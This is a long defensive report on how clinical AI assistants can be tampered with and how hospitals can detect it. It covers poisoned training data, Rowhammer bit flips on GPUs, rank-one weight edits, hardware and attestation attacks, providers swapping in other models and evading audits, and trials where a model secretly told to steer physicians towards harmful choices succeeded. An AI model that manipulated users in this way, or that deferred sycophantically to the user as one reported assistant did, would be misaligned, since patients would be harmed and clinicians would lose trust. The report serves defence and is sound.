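Abtahi estimates that a hospital would usually take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, partly because privacy rules make it hard to compare cases across patients and institutions. This estimate is a judgement about hypothetical attacks, not documented incidents.

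A hospital that trains a model on its own records has some control over this risk. Abtahi's main suspect is an employee who adds data as part of their normal job, such as a radiology technician. If the hospital records who contributed each example and has a second person review changes, it can at least remove one person's contributions and retrain. A hospital that buys a finished model has to rely on the developer to do this.

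### Signing the model's files

Once training ends, the developer can protect the result with a signature.

1. The developer computes a hash of every file that makes up the model and lists the hashes in one document.
2. The developer signs that list with a secret key.
3. Before starting the model, the hospital's software recomputes the hashes from its own copy and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anything differs, it refuses to load the model.

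The list should cover more than the main weights. Many systems add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model. An attacker who replaced an unsigned adapter could change the system's behavior without touching the signed files.

Checking a model's signature can catch changes that ordinary testing misses. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, then uploaded it under a misspelling of the original developer's name. The two models' scores on a standard test differed by only 0.1 percentage points, but the copy would have lacked the real developer's signature.

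A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the developer signed. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will have signed a poisoned model, and the signature check will still pass. A signed list of the training data would help investigators later, but it would not prove that the data was harmless.

Before deployment, Abtahi suggests running a new version alongside the previous two and models from other vendors, then having clinicians review the cases where they disagree. This could expose a false dose that the model gives every time, but not one that depends on a trigger, unless a test case happened to contain that trigger. Models from different vendors may also give the same false dose if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages. Abtahi describes these arrangements as theoretical and unvalidated.

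### How one changed bit ruins a model

The signature check verifies files on a disk. To answer questions, the software copies the weights into the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, where they may stay for weeks. The security firm Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), calls the difference between the verified file and the running copy an "integrity gap".

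One way to change the running copy is Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. If a program reads one row often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip between 0 and 1, so the program can damage data without opening it.

The harm depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number made up of a sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a number *e*, and ten bits that form a fraction *f*. For ordinary values,

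value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1,024).

The weight 0.5 has *s* = 0, *f* = 0 and *e* = 14, which is 01110 in binary, so its value is 2⁻¹. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the value to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would rarely matter.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia GPU, a workstation card called the A6000. They produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip in the top exponent bit of one weight cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.1 percent in the worst case. These models sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so random guessing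 would also be right 0.1 percent of the time.

To carry out the attack, the attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company rents one GPU to several customers in turn. The GPU's error correction also had to be off, which some cloud companies allow because error correction slows the GPU and takes up memory.

A language model with similar damage would most likely produce nonsense, which a doctor would notice at once.

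### What GPUThor achieves with error correction on and off

After the GPUHammer attack, Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction. Its cards store an extra byte of checking data for every 16 bytes, which lets them repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error, in which case the card wrongly changes a fourth bit and continues with bad data.

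In August 2026, the same group and a fourth researcher published a much stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Earlier attacks directed much of their effort at decoy rows to distract the chip's built-in defence. The researchers worked out when that defence operates and concentrated on the rows next to their target. GPUThor produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

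| | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| Cards attacked | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A6000 only |
| Flipped bits per gigabyte | About 73,000 to 378,000 | Not reported |
| Blocks with two flipped bits | 387 | 94 detected errors, which the card couldn't repair |
| Blocks with three flipped bits | 2, both on the A5000 | 1, which the card failed to detect |
| Time to take over the computer | About a minute | Four days of preparation, then under two minutes |

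Some news coverage mixes up the two columns. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports 387 double and two triple errors, and a takeover of all four cards, with error correction on. The paper reports those errors with error correction off, and a takeover with it on for the A6000 alone. The other three cards belonged to a cloud company that didn't let the researchers turn error correction on.

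With error correction on, the most common result is a crash. Each detected double error makes the card unusable until someone resets it, and Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour. They could also take over the whole computer, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after a double error and programs can use the corrupted data in that time. This method works only if the computer's IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which memory a device can reach, is off. The undetected triple error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

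Silent errors in a model's weights are therefore possible even with error correction on, but they were rare. The researchers found one in tests that took at least a day for each of four memory sections. They used it to take over the computer. For a hospital, this is more dangerous than a random error because an attacker with full control can deliberately rewrite any weight.

The attacker still has to get a program running on the card. On a machine that runs only the hospital's software, a malicious package like the one that reached LiteLLM's users in March could do this. Large providers mostly use data-centre GPUs with a different kind of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues produced no bit flips in the HBM cards they tested. A hospital that runs its own model on one of the four workstation cards is more exposed.

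The Next Web reports that Nvidia now advises owners to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, watch the card's error counts and restrict untrusted programs. Error correction is still worth having because it stops nearly all single-bit flips. The error counts are less dependable because the counter for corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November, so owners of these cards should assume that attackers have it.

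### Changing one answer and leaving the rest alone

An attacker with full access to memory can insert false facts into a language model without breaking it. One way is to use rank-one model editing (ROME), which researchers developed to correct individual facts without retraining the model.

A simplified version shows why the change is so hard to notice. Treat one layer of the model as a table of numbers *W* that turns an input *k* into an output *Wk*. To make that input produce a chosen output *t* instead, the attacker replaces the table with

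*W*′ = *W* + (*t* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *t*. For any input *j* orthogonal to *k*, *k*ᵀ*j* is zero, so the output *W*′*j* is the same as *Wj*.

Suppose the table is (1, 2), enoxaparin is the input (1, 0) and another drug is (0, 1). The model then outputs doses of 1 mg per kilogram for enoxaparin and 2 for the other drug. To raise the enoxaparin dose to 1.5, the attacker adds 0.5 × (1, 0), which makes the table (1.5, 2). The enoxaparin dose is now wrong, and the other drug's dose is unchanged. Inputs in a real model have thousands of numbers and overlap with one another, so an edit usually has some side effects, but a general accuracy test can easily miss them.

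In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe running this kind of attack in a laboratory. A malicious module in the Python software that ran the model rewrote its weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. They explain that most security tools watch the main processor and miss changes on the GPU. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a tool that looks for such changes.

### Eclypsium's attack through the server's hardware

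On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on changing a model through the hardware around it. In *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the journalist 何 (2026) describes two altered answers that the firm demonstrated. In one, the changed weights raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The change took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

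Either answer could mislead a professional. Some patients with chest pain can safely stay at home, so a nurse who handles calls might accept the advice. An analyst would find the Taiwan estimate even harder to check, because nobody knows the correct probability.

The attacker needs considerable access first. According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, the attack starts from one of two components:

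- a data processing unit (DPU), a processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic and can, in this attack, read and change the server's memory
- a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer through which administrators manage the server remotely

The attack also works only if certain security protections are off. This is consistent with the reply from Nvidia's spokesperson, who said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium says that how well these controls work depends on how the operator configures and uses them, so the companies disagree more about how worried customers should be than about how the attack works.

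Access to a BMC is more common than it should be. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's security researchers found in BMC software and nine working attacks they built. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that scans in 2026 found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. Nobody knows how many of those servers run AI models or have the relevant protections turned off.

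Eclypsium sells a product that checks AI servers for this kind of tampering, so it profits if customers find the threat alarming. But its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration, and two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. It therefore seems reasonable to accept that the attack works under the stated conditions. Two chosen answers don't show how precisely an attacker could steer a model, or whether its other answers would stay normal enough to avoid suspicion.

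*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. For a hospital that runs its own model, installing updates promptly, keeping the management network unreachable from the internet and checking that memory protections are on will probably do more than any specialised detector.

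### Protecting the running model and proving what it is

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a program and its data in a protected area of memory. Neither the rest of the machine, including its operating system, nor its administrators should be able to read that area or change it undetected. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this protection now extends to Nvidia's GPUs and separates the company that owns the model, the customer who owns the data and the operator who runs the machine. A compromised data processing unit (DPU) outside the protected area could still interrupt the model, but rewriting the model's weights should become much harder.

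The hospital also needs to know that the protection is on and that the approved model is loaded. It can check both through attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software and model were loaded. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) starts from a pair of keys built into the device and a certificate from the device's maker.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
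2. As the server starts, it records a hash of each piece of software before running it.
3. The software that loads the model hashes the model's files and adds the result to the record.
4. The hospital's software sends a new random number.
5. The chip signs the record and the random number with its secret key.
6. The hospital checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares each hash with its list of approved values. If everything matches, it sends the patient's data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

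As with signed answers, the random number rules out an old record. Buyers should ask about the hash of the model's files, because evidence about the hardware and drivers alone doesn't identify the model.

A successful check proves which software and model the server loaded, provided that the manufacturer's keys are still secret and the approved list is correct. The approved software may still be unsafe. If it already includes a malicious Python module, the hash will match and the module will run inside the protected area, where confidential computing does not stop it from editing the weights. A model that was poisoned in training and then approved will also pass the check.

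Attackers can also forge the evidence itself. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, which helped them recover the secret keys that sign attestation records. With those keys, they could make an unprotected system look protected, including one that used Nvidia's GPUs.

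TEE.fail requires administrator rights and physical access to the server, and chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A remote attacker would rarely have that access, but the company that owns the data centre does. Attestation therefore gives more assurance against tampering by hackers and other customers than by a dishonest operator. A hospital can ask where the servers are, who can open them, and whether its software rejects certificates that the manufacturer has withdrawn.

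### Checking whether a provider has switched models

Most hospitals will use a model on someone else's servers. The provider could save money by running a smaller model under the advertised name, or a compressed copy of the right one that stores each weight with fewer bits. A signature on each answer doesn't prove which model produced it, because the provider chooses which model name to sign. Asking the model what it is isn't reliable either, since an operator can put any name in the system prompt.

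Auditors therefore compare answers. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University put the same prompts to commercial services and to genuine copies of four open Llama models from Meta. Their statistical test uses a similarity score *S* for any two answers and calculates

*D* = average *S*(genuine, genuine) + average *S*(service, service) − 2 × average *S*(genuine, service).

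If both sets of answers come from the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose pairs of genuine answers score 0.60 on average, pairs of answers from the service also score 0.60, and mixed pairs score 0.50. Then *D* = 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.00 = 0.20, and the auditor tests whether chance could produce a gap that large.

Of the 31 services tested in 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the genuine model's. The services have changed since then. Compression, different settings or a software fault could each cause a difference, so the result doesn't show that the 11 providers were dishonest. But any of these causes would mean that a hospital's approval tests no longer describe the system in use.

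A provider that expects an audit can evade it. If it sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, *D* falls to a hundredth of its former value, from 0.20 to 0.002 in the example, because *D* depends on the square of the share. The auditor would then need far more answers to detect the substitution. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send those to the genuine model. Researchers at Berkeley concluded in 2025 that comparing text alone is weak against such tactics. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each token works better, but many services don't reveal them.

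Customers of a closed model have no genuine copy to run. A hospital that buys access through a cloud company can compare the answers with those from the developer's own service. If it buys directly from the developer, it can only compare today's answers with those it saved during approval, and a difference could come from an announced update. The contract should therefore name a fixed version and require notice before any change.

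Audits are also poor at finding a targeted edit. If someone has changed only the enoxaparin dose, and one question in 10,000 is about that dose, an audit of 500 random questions has about a 5 percent chance of including such a question. The test cases that staff regularly run on the live system should therefore include the doses that would do the most harm if wrong.

### Four ways to get the same false dose

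An attack at any stage, or a switch by the provider to a weaker model, could cause the system to wrongly treat 1.5 mg per kilogram as the twice-daily dose of enoxaparin.

| Check | Poisoned training data | Model file replaced after signing | Weights edited in memory | Provider runs another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the files | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Works only if the hospital loads the model itself |
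| Attestation that includes the model's hash | Misses it | Catches it | Misses a change made after loading | Catches it, unless the operator can forge the evidence |
| Confidential computing | No effect | No effect | Blocks edits from outside the protected area | No effect |
| Comparing answers with a genuine copy | Misses it, because the copy has the same fault | May catch it | Catches a collapse, but probably not one false dose | Often catches it, unless the provider prepares for the test |

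A hospital that runs its own model can check signatures today at almost no cost, and should do so each time the model loads. Regularly restarting the model from the signed files would also remove edits that exist only in memory, although an attacker who still had access could repeat them. A hospital that relies on an outside provider should ask for attestation that covers the model's files, but this may not be available for the model it wants.

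The hospital's own dose calculation, described earlier, would reject the 87 mg dose whatever caused the model's error. Checks on the model matter most for advice that no such formula can test, such as whether a patient with chest pain should come to the hospital.

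## Designing a human check that catches altered advice

When no formula can test a piece of advice, the last protection is the person who reads it, and FDA's guidance also relies on that person. Until October 2026, little direct evidence showed whether experts notice advice that someone has deliberately made harmful.

### How 225 physicians responded to harmful advice

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026, medRxiv preprint) reports a trial with 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. The physicians went through anonymised cases one decision at a time, choosing tests and treatments with the help of a conversational AI.

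Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to guide the physician to the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. Experts determined by consensus which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Model told to help | Model told to steer towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
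| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decisions. After adjustment, the harmful-decision rate differed by 47 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 43 to 51. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

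The trial compared a helpful model with a hostile one and had no condition without AI. Some of the fall from 83 to 25 percent therefore comes from losing good advice, and nobody knows how often these physicians would have chosen the harmful options unaided. The comparison is still the right one for a hospital whose staff already use an assistant, because it shows what an attacker could gain by taking the assistant over.

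The physicians' decisions also affected no patients, so some physicians may have been less careful than they are at work. A real ward has nurses and pharmacists who might object to a physician's decision.

The biggest difference from the enoxaparin example is that this adversary held a conversation, so it could answer doubts and build its case over several decisions. Someone who changes one stored weight can't do that. The trial most resembles an attack on the system prompt, like the one CodeWall said was possible at McKinsey. The trial's 49 percent is a poor estimate of the share of doctors who would accept an 85 mg dose. The true share could be lower, because no one is arguing for the false dose, or higher, because an ordinary-looking dose gives doctors little reason to object.

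People outside medicine seem to react similarly. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds of preferring it roughly five to eight times. Depending on the adviser and the type of decision, 76 to 87 percent of participants still called these advisers helpful. A hospital that asks staff to rate each answer would probably learn very little about tampering.

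### What training and experience add

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. About 70 percent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

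For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This group averaged 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered suggestions. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the second group, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. If these averages include the three cases with sound suggestions, as they seem to, the loss on the altered cases was probably about twice as large.

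All 44 physicians took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped, as Bihorac (2026) points out in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. It does show that physicians remained prone to error after 20 hours of training. A warning alone has limits too, since most of the altered scans described earlier fooled radiologists who knew about the attack.

In some studies, experience helps people resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures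 were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

In a study of skin diagnosis by Orson Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students deferred to wrong answers more often.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Barrit and colleagues, unless an adversary that argues back cancels out the benefit of experience. In any case, doctors can use their general experience with patients to recognize that 580 mg of enoxaparin is absurd, but not to determine whether a particular patient weighs 58 or 85 kg.

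Doctors may not learn from the consequences either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes. A doctor whose patient bleeds on 85 mg might likewise blame the drug or the illness before questioning the recorded weight.

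### Unsafe doses that doctors did reject

An earlier experiment had a much better outcome. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, could change their doses, and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out.

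The physicians stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92 percent counting the cases where they asked for a senior or second opinion. The nurse then argued for the unsafe recommendation up to three times, and only 2 of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had already committed to their own dose, and the researchers had told them the AI had not yet been tested on live patients. The question about stopping the recommendation also gave them a reason to be suspicious. A recommendation of 85 mg of enoxaparin on a busy ward would have none of these features.

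The physicians also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who behaved like this would probably stop it, along with about 290 safe ones, so a security team could not treat each refusal as a sign of an attack. Many of the physicians' refusals of safe recommendations may have been reasonable, because sepsis has no single correct dose and their own prescriptions varied widely.

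People may defer to AI advice less in everyday practice than laboratory studies suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that patients used before specialist visits. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not test whether the doctors would have caught altered advice.

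### Deciding before seeing the advice

One common proposal is to make doctors record their own judgement before the software shows them the AI's, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. But when Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested the proposal with a failing AI, recording a judgement first didn't help (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026).

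In one study, 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The AI was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then on 60, 50 and 0 percent of the next three sets of ten. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. In the last ten recordings, 52 percent of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

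The group that answered first did as well unaided at the end as at the beginning, but its members often gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly.

This suggests a different design, which has had little testing so far. The software itself should save the doctor's first answer and compare it with the AI's. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the doctor has to get new information, such as another measurement, before adopting the AI's answer.

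For enoxaparin, the doctor should estimate the patient's weight by looking at her before opening the record. A dose calculated from the record would rely on the false weight of 85 kg. Suppose the doctor guesses 62 kg and the software allows a 20 percent difference. The recorded weight is 37 percent higher than the guess, so the software prompts for a new weighing. It would do so even if the doctor guessed 68 kg, which is 10 kg too high.

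Deciding before seeing the AI's advice adds a modest amount of time. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 US physicians working on diagnostic cases. Those who decided first took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI first took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Without six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Guessing a weight should take only a few seconds.

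Both groups with AI scored higher (82 and 85 percent) than physicians without it (75 percent), so removing the assistant would lower scores. The order made no significant difference to the overall scores, but the AI's advice was mostly good, so this result is weak evidence about whether order affects how well physicians catch bad advice.

Bihorac describes an analysis of 58 exchanges from the same trial. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them, and 3 percent when it had answered first. This happened even though the developers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. An assistant that sees the physician's diagnoses may simply agree with them, so the software should withhold them from the model.

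### Showing source values next to the recommendation

People defer to software more when its output is hard to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Showing the weight beside the dose makes the output easier to verify.

In one case from the Qazi trial, a woman had drooping eyelids and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited a muscle test that the physicians had never received. If the software had listed the patient's actual test results next to the suggestion, the missing test would have been easier to spot.

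The AI's own explanations are a poor substitute. Bihorac cites a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. In the simulated ward, physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they spent no extra time on the explanations and hardly went back to the patient's chart.

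The values should therefore come from the record system, not from the model's text, and appear where the doctor is already looking. For example, the screen might show "85 mg every 12 hours" and directly below it "Weight 85 kg, entered today. Previous weight 59 kg, two months ago." If an attacker had changed only the answer, the screen would show 85 mg next to a weight of 58 kg. Doctors could read the line in a few seconds, but they might stop doing so after dozens of prescriptions. None of these experiments tested such a display.

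### A second opinion with its own data

The physicians in the simulated ward often asked a senior colleague for help. This is useful for problems of judgement, but not if the senior doctor, or a second AI model, reads the same false weight.

A second check also loses its value if the first person reveals the expected answer. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines in a children's hospital and found that independent double checks were rare, because the first nurse usually shared information that primed the second. A nurse who reweighs the patient should therefore not see the recorded weight until the new one is in the system. Reweighing takes longer if the patient can't stand and needs a bed scale or a hoist.

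### Limits that software enforces

A warning leaves the decision with the doctor, while a hard stop blocks the order until someone resolves the problem. A hard stop is more difficult to ignore, but one triggered by mistake can delay treatment a patient needs.

Hard stops are therefore best kept for clear contradictions, such as a dose that doesn't match the recorded weight. They need an emergency override that requires the user to give a reason, which a pharmacist reads afterwards.

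Doctors who keep seeing false warnings are likely to stop reading them. None of these trials measured how many false warnings it takes.

A hospital can work out how many interruptions a rule will cause. If the assistant proposes 200 weight-based doses a day, a rule that wrongly stops 5 percent of them produces ten false alarms daily. At 1 percent, it produces two, which a pharmacist could follow up by telephone. The hospital should run each new rule silently for a few weeks, count the alarms, and adjust the limits before showing alarms to staff.

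Doctors also need to feel free to disagree with the AI. Those who reject its advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research covered in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). This gives doctors a reason to accept a dose they doubt. A hospital can reduce the pressure by making it quick to record a reason for refusing advice, and by stating in its policy that a refusal with a reason is acceptable practice.

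### Combining the checks for one dose

The table applies each check to two versions of the enoxaparin attack. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | Stored weight changed from 58 to 85 kg | Only the answer changed to 85 mg | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor guesses the weight first | Catches it, if software makes the comparison | Catches it, if software also compares the dose | A few seconds |
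| Screen shows the weight and earlier ones | Works if the doctor reads the line | Works if the doctor reads the line | A few seconds |
| Nurse reweighs the patient without seeing the record | Catches it | Catches it, if software recalculates the dose | A minute or more |
| Software recalculates the dose and blocks a mismatch | Misses it, unless it also checks earlier weights | Catches it | None, unless it blocks an order |

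The recalculation should run on every order, because it takes no staff time when the numbers agree. Weighing the patient again takes the most time, so the software should request it only in the cases described earlier or when the recorded weight conflicts with the doctor's guess. A doctor who prescribes by telephone can't guess the weight by eye but could ask the nurse at the bedside.

Advice that no formula covers needs a different rule. For example, an attacker might alter an assistant so that it tells patients with chest pain to stay at home. The nurse handling the call could record how urgent it seems before seeing the advice. If the assistant then rates the call as less urgent, the nurse's rating would stand until a second clinician has spoken to the patient. Some patients would come to hospital unnecessarily, and the second clinician would need several minutes for each disputed call.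 An attacker could still flood the emergency department by making the advice too cautious, but staff would notice that much sooner than a patient wrongly left at home.

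## Monitoring a live system and responding to suspected tampering

Checks on individual orders will miss some altered advice. A hospital also needs to monitor the assistant's answers as a group and know what to do when something looks wrong.

### Why average accuracy misses a targeted change

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, ten of them enoxaparin doses, and an attacker alters one of the ten. If the assistant normally gets 95 percent of its answers right, its accuracy falls to 94.9 percent. A team that grades 500 random answers a month wouldn't notice the drop, because its score would vary by about one percentage point by chance. Accuracy on enoxaparin falls from 95 to 85.5 percent, which is much easier to see, but only if the team scores that drug separately.

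General tests can miss even faults that affect many users. In September 2025, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude's answers to three software bugs. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Hospital monitoring has a similar gap. Abtahi notes that data-quality checks look for wrong labels and technical failures but miss deliberately crafted examples.

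### How many answers to review

If an attacker alters a fraction *p* of all answers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all unaltered is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered answer, that number has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1 percent of answers are altered, reviewers need to check 299 answers. If 0.1 percent are altered, as in the example, they need to check 2,995. At five minutes per answer, that takes about 25 hours in the first case and 250 in the second.

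The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every altered answer they see. If they recognise only half, *p* becomes *p*/2, which raises 299 to 598 and 2,995 to 5,990. The actual recognition rate may be lower than half. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models records of AI agents' software work, some of which the researchers had carefully altered in one place. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the clean ones. One AI model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. At a recognition rate of 37 percent, 299 becomes 809.

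Reviewing only the answers an attacker is most likely to target saves most of this work. The attacker in the example alters one answer in 1,000 overall but one in ten of the enoxaparin doses. Reviewing 29 enoxaparin answers, about three days' worth, is therefore enough if reviewers check each dose against an independent record of the patient's weight. Covering 20 high-risk drugs this way takes 580 reviews, still far fewer than 2,995. The saving depends on guessing the target correctly, because reviewing drug doses would not reveal altered advice about chest pain.

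### Why most alarms are false

Software can screen every answer, but attacks are rare, and that makes its alarms hard to trust. If *s* is the share of altered answers that a detector catches and *f* is the share of normal answers that it wrongly flags, the share of its alarms that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 100 of an assistant's 100,000 answers are altered, a detector that catches 95 percent of altered answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal ones will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be correct.

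Adding a second check changes this considerably if its errors are independent of the first's. The table covers the case where every check has the same error rates and staff investigate only when all the checks raise an alarm.

| Checks | Altered answers caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Two, independent | 90 | 250 | 27% |
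| Three, independent | 86 | 12 | 87% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 90 | 2,498 | 3.5% |

The second check runs only on the 51 or so answers a day that the first one flags, so it can be slower and more expensive. A pharmacist would then see three or four alarms a day. But the last row shows how quickly the benefit disappears when the checks make the same mistakes. Two programs that both look for odd wording, or for uncertainty in the model's output, are likely to flag the same harmless answers. Both would also miss a false weight if they read it from the same record. Either program would be much better paired with a check that compares the weight with the scale's own reading.

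*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) restates Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that detecting intruders takes a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. In the example, a single detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 normal answers for even half of its alarms to be right.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a program for detecting malicious commands. The program produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later attributed to the low base rate of malicious commands. They still preferred extra false alarms to missed attacks because human analysts could sift through the alarms. That is reasonable for a company with a full-time security team, but it would be a poor policy on a hospital ward, where the people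 checking the alarms are also treating patients.

### Known-answer tests

Staff can regularly test the assistant with questions about invented patients to which they already know the answers. For example, the answer for a 58 kg woman with a leg clot should be 58 mg. The test has to pass through the same screens, servers and intermediaries as a real question, or it will miss any tampering there.

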